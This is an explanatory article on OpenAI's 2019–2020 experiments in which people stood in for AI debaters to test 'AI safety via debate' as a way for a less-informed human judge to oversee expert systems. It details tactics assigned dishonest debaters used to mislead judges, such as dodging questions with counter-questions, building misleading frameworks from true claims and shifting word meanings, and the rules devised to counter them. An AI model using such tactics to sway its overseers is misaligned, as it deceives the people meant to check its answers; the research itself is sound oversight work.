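# How OpenAI's human debate experiments changed their rules, 2019–2020

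## What AI safety via debate proposes and why OpenAI tested it with people

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two copies of one model answer a question and argue about it in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. The judge decides which copy won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. In 2019 and 2020, a small team there tested it with people debating in place of the AI models. One debater was assigned to argue for a wrong answer, and when that debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules.

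### Supervising work that nobody can check

The usual ways of teaching a system what people want depend on someone who can tell good work from bad. The system can imitate people on tasks they can do themselves, and people may still recognise a good result on tasks they can't do. For example, hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it did one. When people can't judge the result either, their approval rewards whatever looks good to them. In *Writeup*, the team's first account of its experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a system that learned the wrong behaviour in a three-dimensional simulator because its evaluators watched a two-dimensional clip in which the behaviour looked right. They compare this to hiring a physicist and basing the pay on how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and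 incorrect answers.

Debate adds a second expert with a motive to expose the first one's errors or lies. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and the other debater loses. Since human time is expensive, another model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts and replace them in most training games. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

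The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues treat as their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They consider whether this is true in any given setting an empirical question. If it is, the best strategy for both copies is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and a model that plays many games against itself, as the strongest Go programs did, should move towards that strategy.

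In the full proposal, each copy of the model picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. The experiments need a dishonest debater, so the researchers assign the sides beforehand. The honest debater gets the correct answer and may make only true and helpful statements. The dishonest debater gets a clearly worse answer and may use any argument that persuades the judge. If honest play beats every dishonest strategy, a model trained to win should learn to play honestly.

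### One path through the tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues use a question about where to go on holiday to explain why lying might be harder in a debate. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, so he seems to be winning. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. Neither debater has mentioned the beaches, the February weather or the price of flights. A debater who thought one of those mattered more would have raised it, so the judge can treat the one line of argument as evidence about all the lines they left out. An amateur makes a similar inference when guessing which of two Go professionals is stronger from watching a single game.

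The holiday example leaves the mechanism a little vague, and counting makes it exact. Barnes and colleagues use a debate in which the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 prime numbers up to 20. There are 8. The dishonest debater has to support the total with smaller counts, which might look like this:

- 9 primes from 1 to 20 (false; there are 8)
  - 5 primes from 1 to 10 (false; there are 4)
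    - 3 primes from 1 to 5 (true)
    - 2 primes from 6 to 10 (false; only 7 is prime)
  - 4 primes from 11 to 20 (true)

The dishonest debater can choose where to put the extra prime, but if the total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong. The same is true when that half is split again. The honest debater knows which half is wrong and picks it each time, so the judge only has to check two additions and then look at five numbers. A couple more splits would narrow the dispute to whether one number is prime, and a list of a million numbers would take about twenty splits. If the dishonest debater instead attacks the true count of 8, every branch they pick leads to a small claim that is correct.

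All the later work depends on the honest debater being able to steer the debate to the one small step where the false argument fails, so that the judge only has to check that step. *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the proposal, describes the debate as narrowing to "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until one is simple enough to judge directly.

For debate to work as proposed, the dishonest debater has to commit to sub-claims that don't change, the honest debater has to know which of them is false, and the judge has to decide the whole question on one small step. The last requirement conflicts with competitive debating, where debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. Here, a debater only needs to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and can ignore the rest. Irving and colleagues expected that judges might find this unintuitive and keep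 believing a dishonest debater's more exciting points after a duller one had been refuted.

Beth Barnes, who led the human experiments, told Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2021 that a single debate transcript does not have to convince the judge by itself. The judge has to assume that the opponent would have attacked any weak claim, and so accepts the claims that nobody challenged. If the opponent is lazy or clumsy, that assumption fails, and the winner's answer may be wrong.

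### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues support the intuition with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. They replace the judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes. Examples include playing a turn-limited game of Go perfectly and counting the primes below an enormous number. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

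If H answers the question q alone, it can settle only polynomial-time problems. If one debater, Alice, first makes a statement x in favour of "yes", the answer is yes when some x makes H accept, and H can settle any problem whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. If Bob then replies with a statement y in favour of "no", the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice can make some statement that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Further turns add more of these alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions.

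A standard result in the theory of computation is that every PSPACE problem translates into a chain of this kind, with a number of layers that is polynomial in the length of the question. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning move at each turn whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob has a winning reply to everything. So with perfect play the side with the truth wins, and H only has to read one finished game. Barnes and colleagues add that a debate of this form can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because memory about the size of one transcript is enough to search through all possible games, one after another.

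In the prime-counting example, the debaters do far more computation than the judge. For all numbers up to 2ⁿ, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, Bob says which half has a false count, and Alice splits that half. After about n rounds they are arguing over one number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Alice has to know the true counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps. They get the same result for a deterministic simulation that runs for exponentially many steps. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half with the error, and they repeat this until they are arguing over a single step of the simulation.

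The proof therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer the proof only as an analogy and do not expect real machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In her conversation with Filan, Barnes called the assumption "totally unreasonable". The one failure that the team could not fix came from this assumption.

The other idealisation is the judge, H, who never makes a mistake and has no prior opinions. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. One debater names the lemma with the first mistake, and the dispute narrows to a single inference. A careful person could still check its logical form, even though it is full of unfamiliar words. They then raise three concerns that no theorem settles: whether an actual human can do this, whether a debater could slip in a statement that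 only appears logical, and whether the judge would show belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for conclusions one already holds.

### Why people stood in for the models

The first experiment used a small image classifier as the judge instead of a person, and the debaters revealed pixels instead of arguing in words. Irving and colleagues took the images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Given six random pixels of a digit, the classifier named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, the true digit won in 88.9% of cases. In that version, the liar had to name the false digit before play began. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side won 74.4% of the time. This was a small test with simple images,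 and the players could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them. Still, it was an early sign that a liar is harder to beat when it can change its story.

OpenAI wrote in May 2018 that language models were not yet good enough to debate in natural language, and early the next year *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) still placed such debate well beyond existing systems. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge. These could address the biggest uncertainty, which concerned the judge, without waiting for better AI. Irving and Askell thought that debate might help only judges above some threshold of ability. A judge who could follow an argument and revise a bias would reach better answers with debate than without it, but debaters could exploit a weaker judge's biases. Nobody knew which side of the threshold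 people were on. Irving and Askell called on social scientists to help find out, and advertised full-time jobs for them in an accompanying OpenAI post.

Human debaters are smarter than their judge in only a limited sense, so the experiments gave them more knowledge than the judge instead. In an early version, only the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. They could say anything, and each could reveal one true pixel to the judge. The honest side usually won these informal games, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent consistent lies quickly, which an AI might do easily.

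Irving and Askell also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science, including Christiano. In one, even the layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater never found out what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, about how fast a quantum computer could solve a well-known logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw the transcript chose correctly. Two debates are weak evidence, and Irving and Askell did not present them as data. They concluded that the structure of a debate "matters a great deal", and the OpenAI team more or less built its later work around that idea.

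OpenAI also had a practical reason to start with debate. The method grew out of iterated amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal, in which a person splits a hard question into sub-questions and passes them to copies of a model. Barnes pointed out to Filan that imitating a tree of 30 sub-questions takes 30 people, because no one is allowed to see the whole tree, while a debate follows one path and needs three people.

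Barnes and colleagues argue that if a non-expert can't get reliable help from human experts under some set of rules, the same rules will probably fail with a model that has superhuman expertise. That seems right for most of the tricks that people discover. Success with people is weaker evidence that the rules will work with models. People may lie badly because they are reluctant or unpracticed, which would make the rules look better than they are. Barnes and colleagues also concede that a format that survives human attack might fail with debaters who argue better than any human.

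### The team and its working loop

A team called "Reflection-Humans" did the first round of work in the second half of 2019. The main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Barnes and Christiano did the second round with substantial help from William Saunders, who built the web interface, and Joe Collman, who helped develop the structured formats. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many of the debates. Barnes and Christiano reported on that round in *Debate update*.

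| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI announces the debate proposal |
| February 2019 | Irving and Askell call for experiments with human debaters |
| July–December 2019 | The Reflection-Humans team runs its first debates |
| February 2020 | Barnes and colleagues publish the first writeup, with a full set of rules |
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano publish the second, with further rule changes and the problem they could not fix |
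| April 2021 | Barnes tells Filan that she no longer works on debate |

The team began with a more conventional plan, to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them statistically with baselines. It dropped that plan when even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still got answers wrong. By the last quarter of 2019 it had settled on a loop:

1. Run debates and see whether the judge reaches the correct answer.
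2. If the rules hold up, try harder to break them, with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers or a bounty.
3. If they fail, find the problem and make it crisp, with an example from a real debate or a theoretical description.
4. Design a rule that removes the problem without obviously creating another.
5. Fit the rule into the format so that people can actually play it, and start again.

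The loop could end with rules that withstood the hardest questions and most devious strategies the team could find. It could also end with a problem that showed why debate can't work for some class of questions, or at least with a dishonest strategy that reliably won. Barnes and colleagues thought this second outcome would be useful too, because it would be a warning that people will misjudge what a superhuman expert tells them.

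The debate work was closer to engineering than to a controlled experiment. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it, and described it as "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be the models. The same few researchers wrote the rules, attacked them and decided what counted as a failure, mostly on a handful of physics puzzles. That is good enough for finding failures, since one repeatable trick is enough to show that a set of rules is broken. A run of wins by the honest debater under the same conditions is much weaker evidence that the rules work, because it may only mean that nobody has thought of the right trick yet.

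## Choosing questions, debaters, judges and a standard of success

In mid-2019, the team originally planned for two debaters to take turns writing up to 350 characters (about sixty words) of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, would then read the finished transcripts and give verdicts.

The researchers meant to compare those verdicts with two baselines. The easier one was how often a judge picked the right answer before reading anything. The harder one was how often a judge was right after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the correct answer or the incorrect one. A debate may beat the easier baseline only because reading something helps, so the harder baseline is the one that measures what the opponent adds. If judges do no better with a debate than with a single explanation, there is no reason to add an opponent.

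Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan partly because Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid by the task, rushed even when screened for intelligence. The researchers also suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters instead of reading a finished transcript. They switched to better judges and let them interact, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. This suggested that the problem was in the debates themselves, where the dishonest debater could often avoid discussing the weak part of the argument. Collecting enough verdicts for the statistical comparisons would have been slow and would only have measured the same failure more precisely.

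### The 90% standard

The team replaced the baselines with a target that judges identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The experimenters and participants should also feel that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage.

In theory, a much lower bar would be enough, because honesty is the best strategy if judges prefer honest play more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. But the team could only try a few dishonest strategies, and a 60% win rate against those would be poor evidence about the ones they had missed.

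The high bar also made testing quicker. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time without a debate and 70% of the time with one. Detecting that difference takes about 350 verdicts in each condition by the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), and the team would have needed new verdicts after every rule change. Far fewer are needed to show that a format is nowhere near 90%. If judges really were right 90% of the time, ten separate debates would produce four or more wrong verdicts only about once in eighty tries. After a result like that, the researchers could stop collecting verdicts and work out what went wrong.

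Establishing success takes more debates. Judges who are right only 80% of the time will still decide ten debates in a row correctly about one time in ten. Ruling out a true accuracy of 90% or lower, at the same 5% level, takes 29 correct verdicts in a row.

The team gave up its control group to gain this speed. Without a baseline, a format that raises judges' accuracy from 40% to 75% looks the same as one that leaves it at 75%, since both miss the 90% target. A pass would also be hard to interpret, because judges can easily reach 90% on easy questions. The experiments therefore depended heavily on finding questions that judges get wrong on their own, and nothing replaced the comparison with a single explanation. The trade seems sensible for a team that expected its rules to fail. Later experiments, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) builds on, went back to measuring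 how debate affects a judge's accuracy.

### Physics puzzles instead of hidden texts

The researchers tried several kinds of question. In one task, the debaters had a complete text and the judge saw only limited quotes from it. This is an easy way to make debaters know more than the judge, because the experimenter only has to withhold the text. But the judge's disadvantage is mostly a lack of access, since an ordinary reader with the whole text could often answer the question.

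Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to face unfamiliar and confusing concepts, since they expected that debate would eventually have to cope with them. They settled on problems from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. The problems are short but tricky, range from mechanics to relativity, and require a careful grasp of physical concepts but little calculation.

The debaters were experts only relative to the judges. Barnes told Filan that they knew more physics than the judges and had thought about it more. The team had a few favourite questions that its debaters understood deeply but that still confused judges. By late 2019 it was testing mostly in-house because the rules still had many easy-to-find failures. Each of the two writeups thanks four contractors by name for taking part. Barnes played both sides in at least one debate.

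The team wanted six things from a question:

| What the team wanted | Why |
|---|---|
| Smart, attentive judges often choose the wrong answer, and debaters reliably choose the right one | Otherwise nobody can tell whether debate works |
| The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well | They need to follow which claims are wrong and how the parts of an argument support each other |
| No simple, knock-down argument settles it | The team wanted problems that bring together several strands of reasoning |
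| It needs little formal mathematics | The team was fairly confident that debate works for formal mathematics and wanted to test fuzzier reasoning |
| The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not just because someone has observed the result | A debater who can't explain an answer gives the judge nothing to check |
| Anyone who understands the problem can see that exactly one answer is right | Otherwise the dishonest debater may have a fair case |

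These demands can conflict, because a problem that baffles smart judges may well baffle the experimenters too. The experimenters could overcome this by reading the answer, discussing it and learning some physics, which the judges had no time to do.

A question about slinkies, the coiled toy springs, failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation for the answer. Videos show definitively how slinkies behave, which can be counterintuitive, but without an explanation, an honest debater could have done little more than point to the video. Barnes and colleagues didn't expect debate to work in such cases and decided to avoid them. That is reasonable when the aim is to isolate one problem at a time, but it narrows what the experiments cover. A lot of expert knowledge consists of rules of thumb that have worked so far, and Barnes later told Filan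 that debate is bad at extracting this kind of knowledge.

Several other questions looked promising until the team started writing the dishonest side's argument. The team then found that each question left something out and that there was a pretty reasonable case for a different answer. It hoped it could often fix such questions by changing the setup.

The researchers were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". Questions chosen this way are useful for finding faults but are a bad sample for estimating how often debate fails, because the team favoured questions on which debates went wrong.

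### The iceberg in the bath

One of the team's favourite questions is whether the water level will be higher, lower or unchanged after a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Barnes called the iceberg version "deceptively tricky". Debates about the question exposed several problems that later rules had to fix.

In *Icebergs in Baths*, a thread on an online physics forum, neorich retells the book's version of the problem. Three baths are full to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water, and one a solid railway spike. According to the book, the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third goes down.

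All three answers follow from the principle that a floating object displaces, or pushes aside, its own weight in water. In *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted*, Walorski explains the plain case by imagining that someone lifts the ice out and leaves a hole in the water where it floated. If the ice weighs one ounce, it takes one ounce of water to fill the hole. The ice melts into exactly that much water, so the level doesn't change.

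The book's solution for the air bubble is to imagine moving it to the top of the iceberg and then popping it. Neither step changes the iceberg's weight, so it displaces as much water as before. What remains is an ordinary iceberg, which melts without changing the water level. The pocket of unfrozen water makes no difference either, because the iceberg displaces water equal in weight to its ice and liquid together, all of which is water in the bath after melting.

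The spike is different because it never turns into water. While the ice holds it up, a one-kilogram spike makes the iceberg displace an extra kilogram of water, which is one litre. When the ice melts, the spike sinks and displaces only its own volume. Iron is nearly eight times as dense as water, so that volume is about an eighth of a litre, and the water level drops. A judge who has just accepted that melting ice doesn't change the water level now has to see why this iceberg is an exception, and a dishonest debater can easily suggest that the air bubble is an exception too.

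Even the book's answer depends on a simplification. neorich objects that air has weight, so the iceberg must displace a little extra water to support the air in the bubble. When the ice melts, the air escapes and the level should fall slightly. The objection has some merit, but the effect is tiny. A litre of air weighs a little over a gram, so it displaces only a little over a millilitre of water. Still, a dishonest debater could use the objection to defend "the level goes down", and the debate would then be about what the question meant instead of physics.

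### Fixing the judges and the questions in 2020

The physics problems continued to cause this kind of doubt in the second round of work. Barnes and Christiano report that debaters were sometimes unsure which answer was correct or which assumptions they could make. The two researchers thought that arguments over definitions were mostly an artefact of the experiment, and that even a long explanation of each question would leave some ambiguity.

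The researchers added a person called the question-definer, whom debaters could ask what the original question meant and whose replies were treated as correct. In the iceberg debate, for example, a debater could ask whether to ignore the weight of the air. The question-definer could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications they usually make, but never saw the debate or the answer to the problem being debated. This kept the question-definer from deliberately favouring one side or giving the answer away. The question-definer was also supposed to know no more physics than a judge. The role did not address ambiguity in what the debaters themselves wrote, which turned out to be a much harder problem.

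The team had gone back to using online workers as judges, this time through Positly, a service that recruits people for studies, but their verdicts were poor. Barnes and Christiano attributed this at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning, so they wrote a short screening test for both. They also added a physics quiz with problems significantly easier than those in the debates. To become a judge, a worker had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one of the physics problems wrong.

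The second condition kept out people who could have answered the debate question by themselves. It partly replaced the old baseline, which measured what judges knew before they read anything, but it was a crude substitute because someone could miss one easy problem through carelessness and still know a fair amount of physics.

Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate might help only judges above some threshold of ability. The team used reasoning questions to try to select judges above that threshold, so a good result would show little about people who fail the screening. This may not matter much for training an AI system, since the developer can choose the judges.

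### The call for people who could cheat

By August 2020 the team wanted outside opponents, and Barnes published a call for "adversarial collaborators" to play the dishonest debater and try to beat the team's trained honest debaters. She described the setup as a set of questions, somewhat complicated rules, a "slightly janky" web interface and a pipeline for selecting good judges on Mechanical Turk. Judges now had five minutes for the final round. Most of the questions were harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, and the team had added a few puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics.

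The call also set out the team's expectation that the person with the better answer would win, provided that they understood why it was better and had practised the honest strategy a bit. Barnes was looking for people who thought this was wrong. The ideal volunteer was good at physics, was very good at argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. They also had to be cooperative outside the debates, when working out the rules of the experiment. Recruiting people who expect the method to fail is better than having its designers attack it.

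But the two sides weren't equally prepared. Trained honest debaters earned $30 an hour, ideally working at least five hours a week for at least two months. The call offered the dishonest side no pay at first, though Barnes asked to hear from anyone who would take part for money or prizes. A model trained by debating itself would have had a lot of practice at both honest and dishonest play. That is a reason to train the honest debaters, but it also makes a volunteer with a few evenings to spare a weak substitute for the dishonest side. If the honest side won such a match, that might only show that the other side needed more time to prepare.

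Barnes planned to start with a small pilot, which would probably expose holes in the experiment's rules that had nothing to do with debate itself. If the team fixed those and still found no problem with the debate mechanism, it would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Four months later, Barnes and Christiano report no result from the pilot and don't mention any prizes.

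### The missing figures

Neither writeup reports judge accuracy or the number of debates. Barnes and colleagues set the 90% target but don't report how often judges met it, or any results for the two baselines they started with. Barnes and Christiano report that they improved the mechanism but give no numbers.

The writeups therefore don't show that any version of the rules reached 90% or came close, or that judges did better with a debate than with one explanation or none. They also don't show how much a particular rule helped, which would require figures from before and after the change.

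Most of the published evidence consists of sample debates, argument trees and descriptions of what dishonest debaters did. These show that particular tricks exist, but not how often they work. When Filan asked Barnes about the problem that ended the project, she said the team had come up with a number of misleading arguments and "eyeballed" them, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works.

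The missing figures matter most for judging whether the rule changes worked. For instance, Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, "seems to help in practice". This is the impression of the people who designed the rule, based on an unknown number of debates, some of them between colleagues.

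## How explicit claims and recursion replaced free-text debate

In the free-text debates of 2019, the honest debater often knew where the opponent's argument went wrong but couldn't get the judge to focus on the flaw. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them and reply with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most convincing point.

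No rule in the free-text format required a message to respond to the one before it, so a debater with no good answer could easily write about something else.

### How a dishonest debater avoided a question about ice

In a debate about the icebergs in the bath, the honest debater got the opponent to agree on an earlier point. They then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, no matter how its density varied from place to place.

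This was a strong question. An air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, because that region of the iceberg weighs almost nothing. If the dishonest debater said yes, they would nearly concede the case of the air bubble. If they said no, they would have to defend a false claim about a fairly simple case, and the honest debater could refute it with the principle that a floating object displaces its own weight in water.

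The dishonest debater did neither, and instead asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. Then they asked the honest debater to explain why their answer was the same for icebergs A and W (presumably the ones containing air and water) when the two had different densities.

The request for clarification sounded careful, but it delayed the debate because the honest debater had to use a turn explaining a question that was already clear enough. The overall density makes no difference as long as the ice floats, but a judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether such a request is useful or just a delay.

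The counter-question was more useful to the dishonest debater. The honest debater could answer that both icebergs displace their own weight, but then the debate would move to a topic the opponent had chosen. If they ignored the question, they would look as evasive as the opponent. Its wording also suggested that icebergs with different densities should affect the water level differently, which was the mistake the dishonest debater needed the judge to make. After two messages, the judge had several open questions to follow and could easily forget the original one.

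Barnes told Filan about similar moves. When the honest debater points out a hidden flaw, the dishonest debater can reply that the real problem is in the honest argument, or pretend that the criticism was about something else.

These moves can succeed just by leaving the judge guessing. The dishonest debater then wins about half the time, so training would reward dishonest play about as often as honest play. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning.

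A remark from the following year suggests that this kind of evasion was common. Barnes and Christiano found it hard to say how useful another dishonest tactic was in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters already had so many others: they could be ambiguous, draw attention away from weak points, or deliberately misinterpret the opponent.

### Why a more careful reader would not solve it

Filan suggested that the rules might be needed only because people read badly, and that a smart enough judge might notice when one debater had pointed out a real flaw and the other had dodged it. Barnes thought the problem was "a bit more fundamental than that".

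She asked Filan to imagine a listener who has excellent comprehension but knows nothing about the subject. Two physicists make claims about a problem, and each says the other's argument has a flaw. The listener may understand every sentence and still not know which alleged flaw to examine, because that depends on the physics, so they would be guessing each time if they chose the next topic.

Even the hour-long debates with clever judges had failed, possibly because a careful judge can notice that a debater hasn't answered a question but can't always tell whether the question mattered.

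The debaters know better than the judge which mistake is real. The honest debater can tell that one line of argument will lead to a plainly false claim, while another will lead to a claim the opponent can defend. Barnes's idea was to have the debaters use this knowledge to choose which claim to examine, so that the judge only had to decide whether that claim was true.

For this to work, an argument must have separate parts that a debater can attack one at a time, and free text doesn't provide them.

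Barnes thought that some of this could help people directly. Someone who knows nothing about a field and wants to hire one of several disagreeing experts could ask them to play the game instead of holding a discussion. She thought politicians would probably refuse, but an employer can make the experts take part because the employer decides who gets paid.

### Attack, construction and speaking order

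Free-text debate had other problems besides evasion. Barnes and colleagues noticed that one debater could gain control of the framework, meaning how everyone breaks the problem down. A dishonest debater could choose the wrong breakdown and then fill it with true claims.

For example, suppose the dishonest debater wants to show that the water level falls when the iceberg with the air bubble melts. They might say:

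- An iceberg with a bubble takes up more room than a solid iceberg of the same weight.
- When the ice melts, the air escapes.
- Air that has escaped takes up no room in the bath.

All three claims are true, so an honest debater who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. But together they encourage the judge to add up volumes, when the right approach is to compare weights. The bubble adds almost no weight, so it only makes more of the iceberg stick out above the surface.

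The team's impression was that debates went worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling case of this kind and the honest debater could only attack it, and better when the honest debater was the one building an argument. Barnes and colleagues do not say how many debates this impression is based on.

Other worries came from outside the experiments. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was concerned that attacking an argument and constructing one might not be equally easy, a known issue in policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and universities. The team also worried that going first or last might be an advantage, because the first speaker can set the framework and the last speaker can make a claim that nobody gets to answer.

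Barnes and Christiano mention a free-text format that balances the roles by holding two debates. One player explains while the other asks questions, and they swap for the second debate. Each player gets to present a case and attack the other's, but the judge still has to follow free text and compare two separate exchanges.

Under the late-2019 rules, both debaters present an argument and object to the other's in every round, making each move simultaneously. Each writes an argument without seeing the opponent's. After they read each other's arguments, each writes objections without seeing the opponent's objections. In a discussion under the writeup, a member of the team confirmed that simultaneous moves worked this way and added that debaters can defend any two rival answers, not just a claim and its denial.

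Simultaneous moves prevent either debater from having the last word in a round. The dishonest debater can still use a misleading framework, but the judge now sees the honest framework next to it from the start. However, debaters can't answer an objection until a later round, so the format depends on choosing well which objection to pursue.

### Formal styles and commitments made in advance

Before settling on these rules, Barnes and colleagues considered several rigid formats, including formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance and various kinds of recursion. All of them exposed a problem with wording, because a debater who commits to a claim can often reinterpret it later to suit whatever part of the argument is under attack.

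The strictest version of advance commitment would have required debaters to list every claim they might want to use, and then refer only to claims on the list. Barnes told Filan that she gave up on this because the list would have to be impossibly long. A debate can go in a huge number of directions, and the opponent would be looking for a question the list didn't cover.

The team kept recursion, in which a new round about one disputed claim settles the whole debate. The team used cross-examination to deal with shifting wording.

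### The late-2019 rules, step by step

Each round starts with a claim and an objection to it. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. The debate also has a depth limit, the maximum number of times it may recurse. The round then goes like this:

1. **Argue.** At the same time, each debater writes two to four claims in support of their side. These claims and the statement that they support must fit into 250 characters, a little over forty words.
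2. **Object.** Each debater reads the other's argument and writes as many objections as they like, again at the same time. They can object to a particular claim or to the overall structure of the argument. All of a debater's objections together must fit into 250 characters.
3. **Concede or challenge.** If the depth limit is above zero, each debater responds to every objection against their own argument. If they concede an objection, it becomes part of their argument. If they challenge it, they accept that the whole debate may depend on whether it was right.
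4. **Recurse.** One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, with a depth limit that is one lower. One player defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. **Judge.** When no challenged objections are left, or the depth limit reaches zero, the judge decides the current round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Debaters can save space by attaching a number to a piece of text and using the number afterwards. For example, they can compare the water displaced in two situations without describing either one again. The judge can trust that each number stands for exactly the text it was attached to.

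In these rounds, the dishonest debater in the ice exchange would have had fewer ways to evade. If the honest debater raised the point about uneven density as an objection, the dishonest debater could concede or challenge it, but not respond with another question. The dishonest debater could also raise objections, but these would form a separate list and wouldn't remove the honest debater's objection. Repeating a strong point wouldn't help much either, because the last round is about one narrow claim, which may have nothing to do with that point. The dishonest debater could still pretend that a word meant something else.

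A concession can also hurt the debater who makes it. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a floating iceberg displaces extra water because of its bubble, then concedes the objection that the bubble adds almost no weight. The objection becomes part of their argument, so the judge reads an argument that undermines itself.

The format also limits how much the judge has to read. Leaving aside cross-examination, a round contains at most 1,000 characters, with 250 for each debater's argument and 250 for each debater's objections. Five rounds come to fewer than 900 words. The full argument can be far larger. If every claim had four supporting claims of its own, five levels of support for one side would contain 1,364 claims, and the judge would read only one path through them.

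*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later paper on recursive debate, makes the same point with a software example. The debaters disagree about a complicated proposed code change. They eventually narrow the dispute to which version of a library the live system runs. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

### Letting the dishonest debater choose the branch

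The rules don't specify how to choose the challenged objection for the next round. To be conservative, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose in their tests, even though the new format was meant to let the honest debater bring the debate to the flaw.

An honest debater should object only to claims that are wrong or conclusions that don't follow, and should challenge only mistaken objections. If they play well, they are right on every branch of the debate the dishonest debater could choose, even one that avoids the worst flaw in the dishonest debater's argument.

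Dishonest debaters can still look for a branch on which the truth is hard to explain to the judge, so honest debaters have to defend the weakest part of their position. If honest debaters reliably win under these conditions, they should do at least as well when they have some say in which branch the debate follows. If they lose, the result is harder to interpret, because they might have won if the branch had been chosen more fairly.

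The 2020 rules removed this advantage for the dishonest side. Barnes and Christiano describe a version in which both debaters propose a place to recurse and the format picks one at random, and a later version in which debaters must give something up to choose the place.

### Counting primes under the new rules

Barnes and colleagues use the prime-counting dispute to show the anatomy of a debate. Under the new rules, it takes three rounds:

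| Round | The dishonest debater's claim | The honest debater's objection | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | The debate recurses on the number of primes up to 10 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | The debate recurses on the primes between 5 and 10 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one | No challenged objections remain, so the judge decides |

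Suppose that in the first round the dishonest debater supports the total of 9 with the same split as before, 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The honest debater objects that there are only 4 primes up to 10.

If the dishonest debater conceded this, their argument would use two counts of 4 to support a total of 9, and the judge can see that these don't add up. So the dishonest debater challenges the objection, which becomes the subject of the second round.

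A dishonest debater who claims there are 5 primes up to 10 might support this by claiming that there are 3 up to 5, which is right, and 2 between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects to the second count.

By the third round, the dishonest debater has committed to a meaning of "between 5 and 10" that excludes 5, so the judge has to check 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Only 7 is prime, so the honest debater wins the round and the debate without the judge having to check any number above 10.

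The dishonest debater could instead have attacked the honest argument by objecting that there are 5 primes from 11 to 20, then chosen to continue the debate on that objection. The honest debater would have challenged it and named 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater would then have had to name a fifth prime, and there isn't one.

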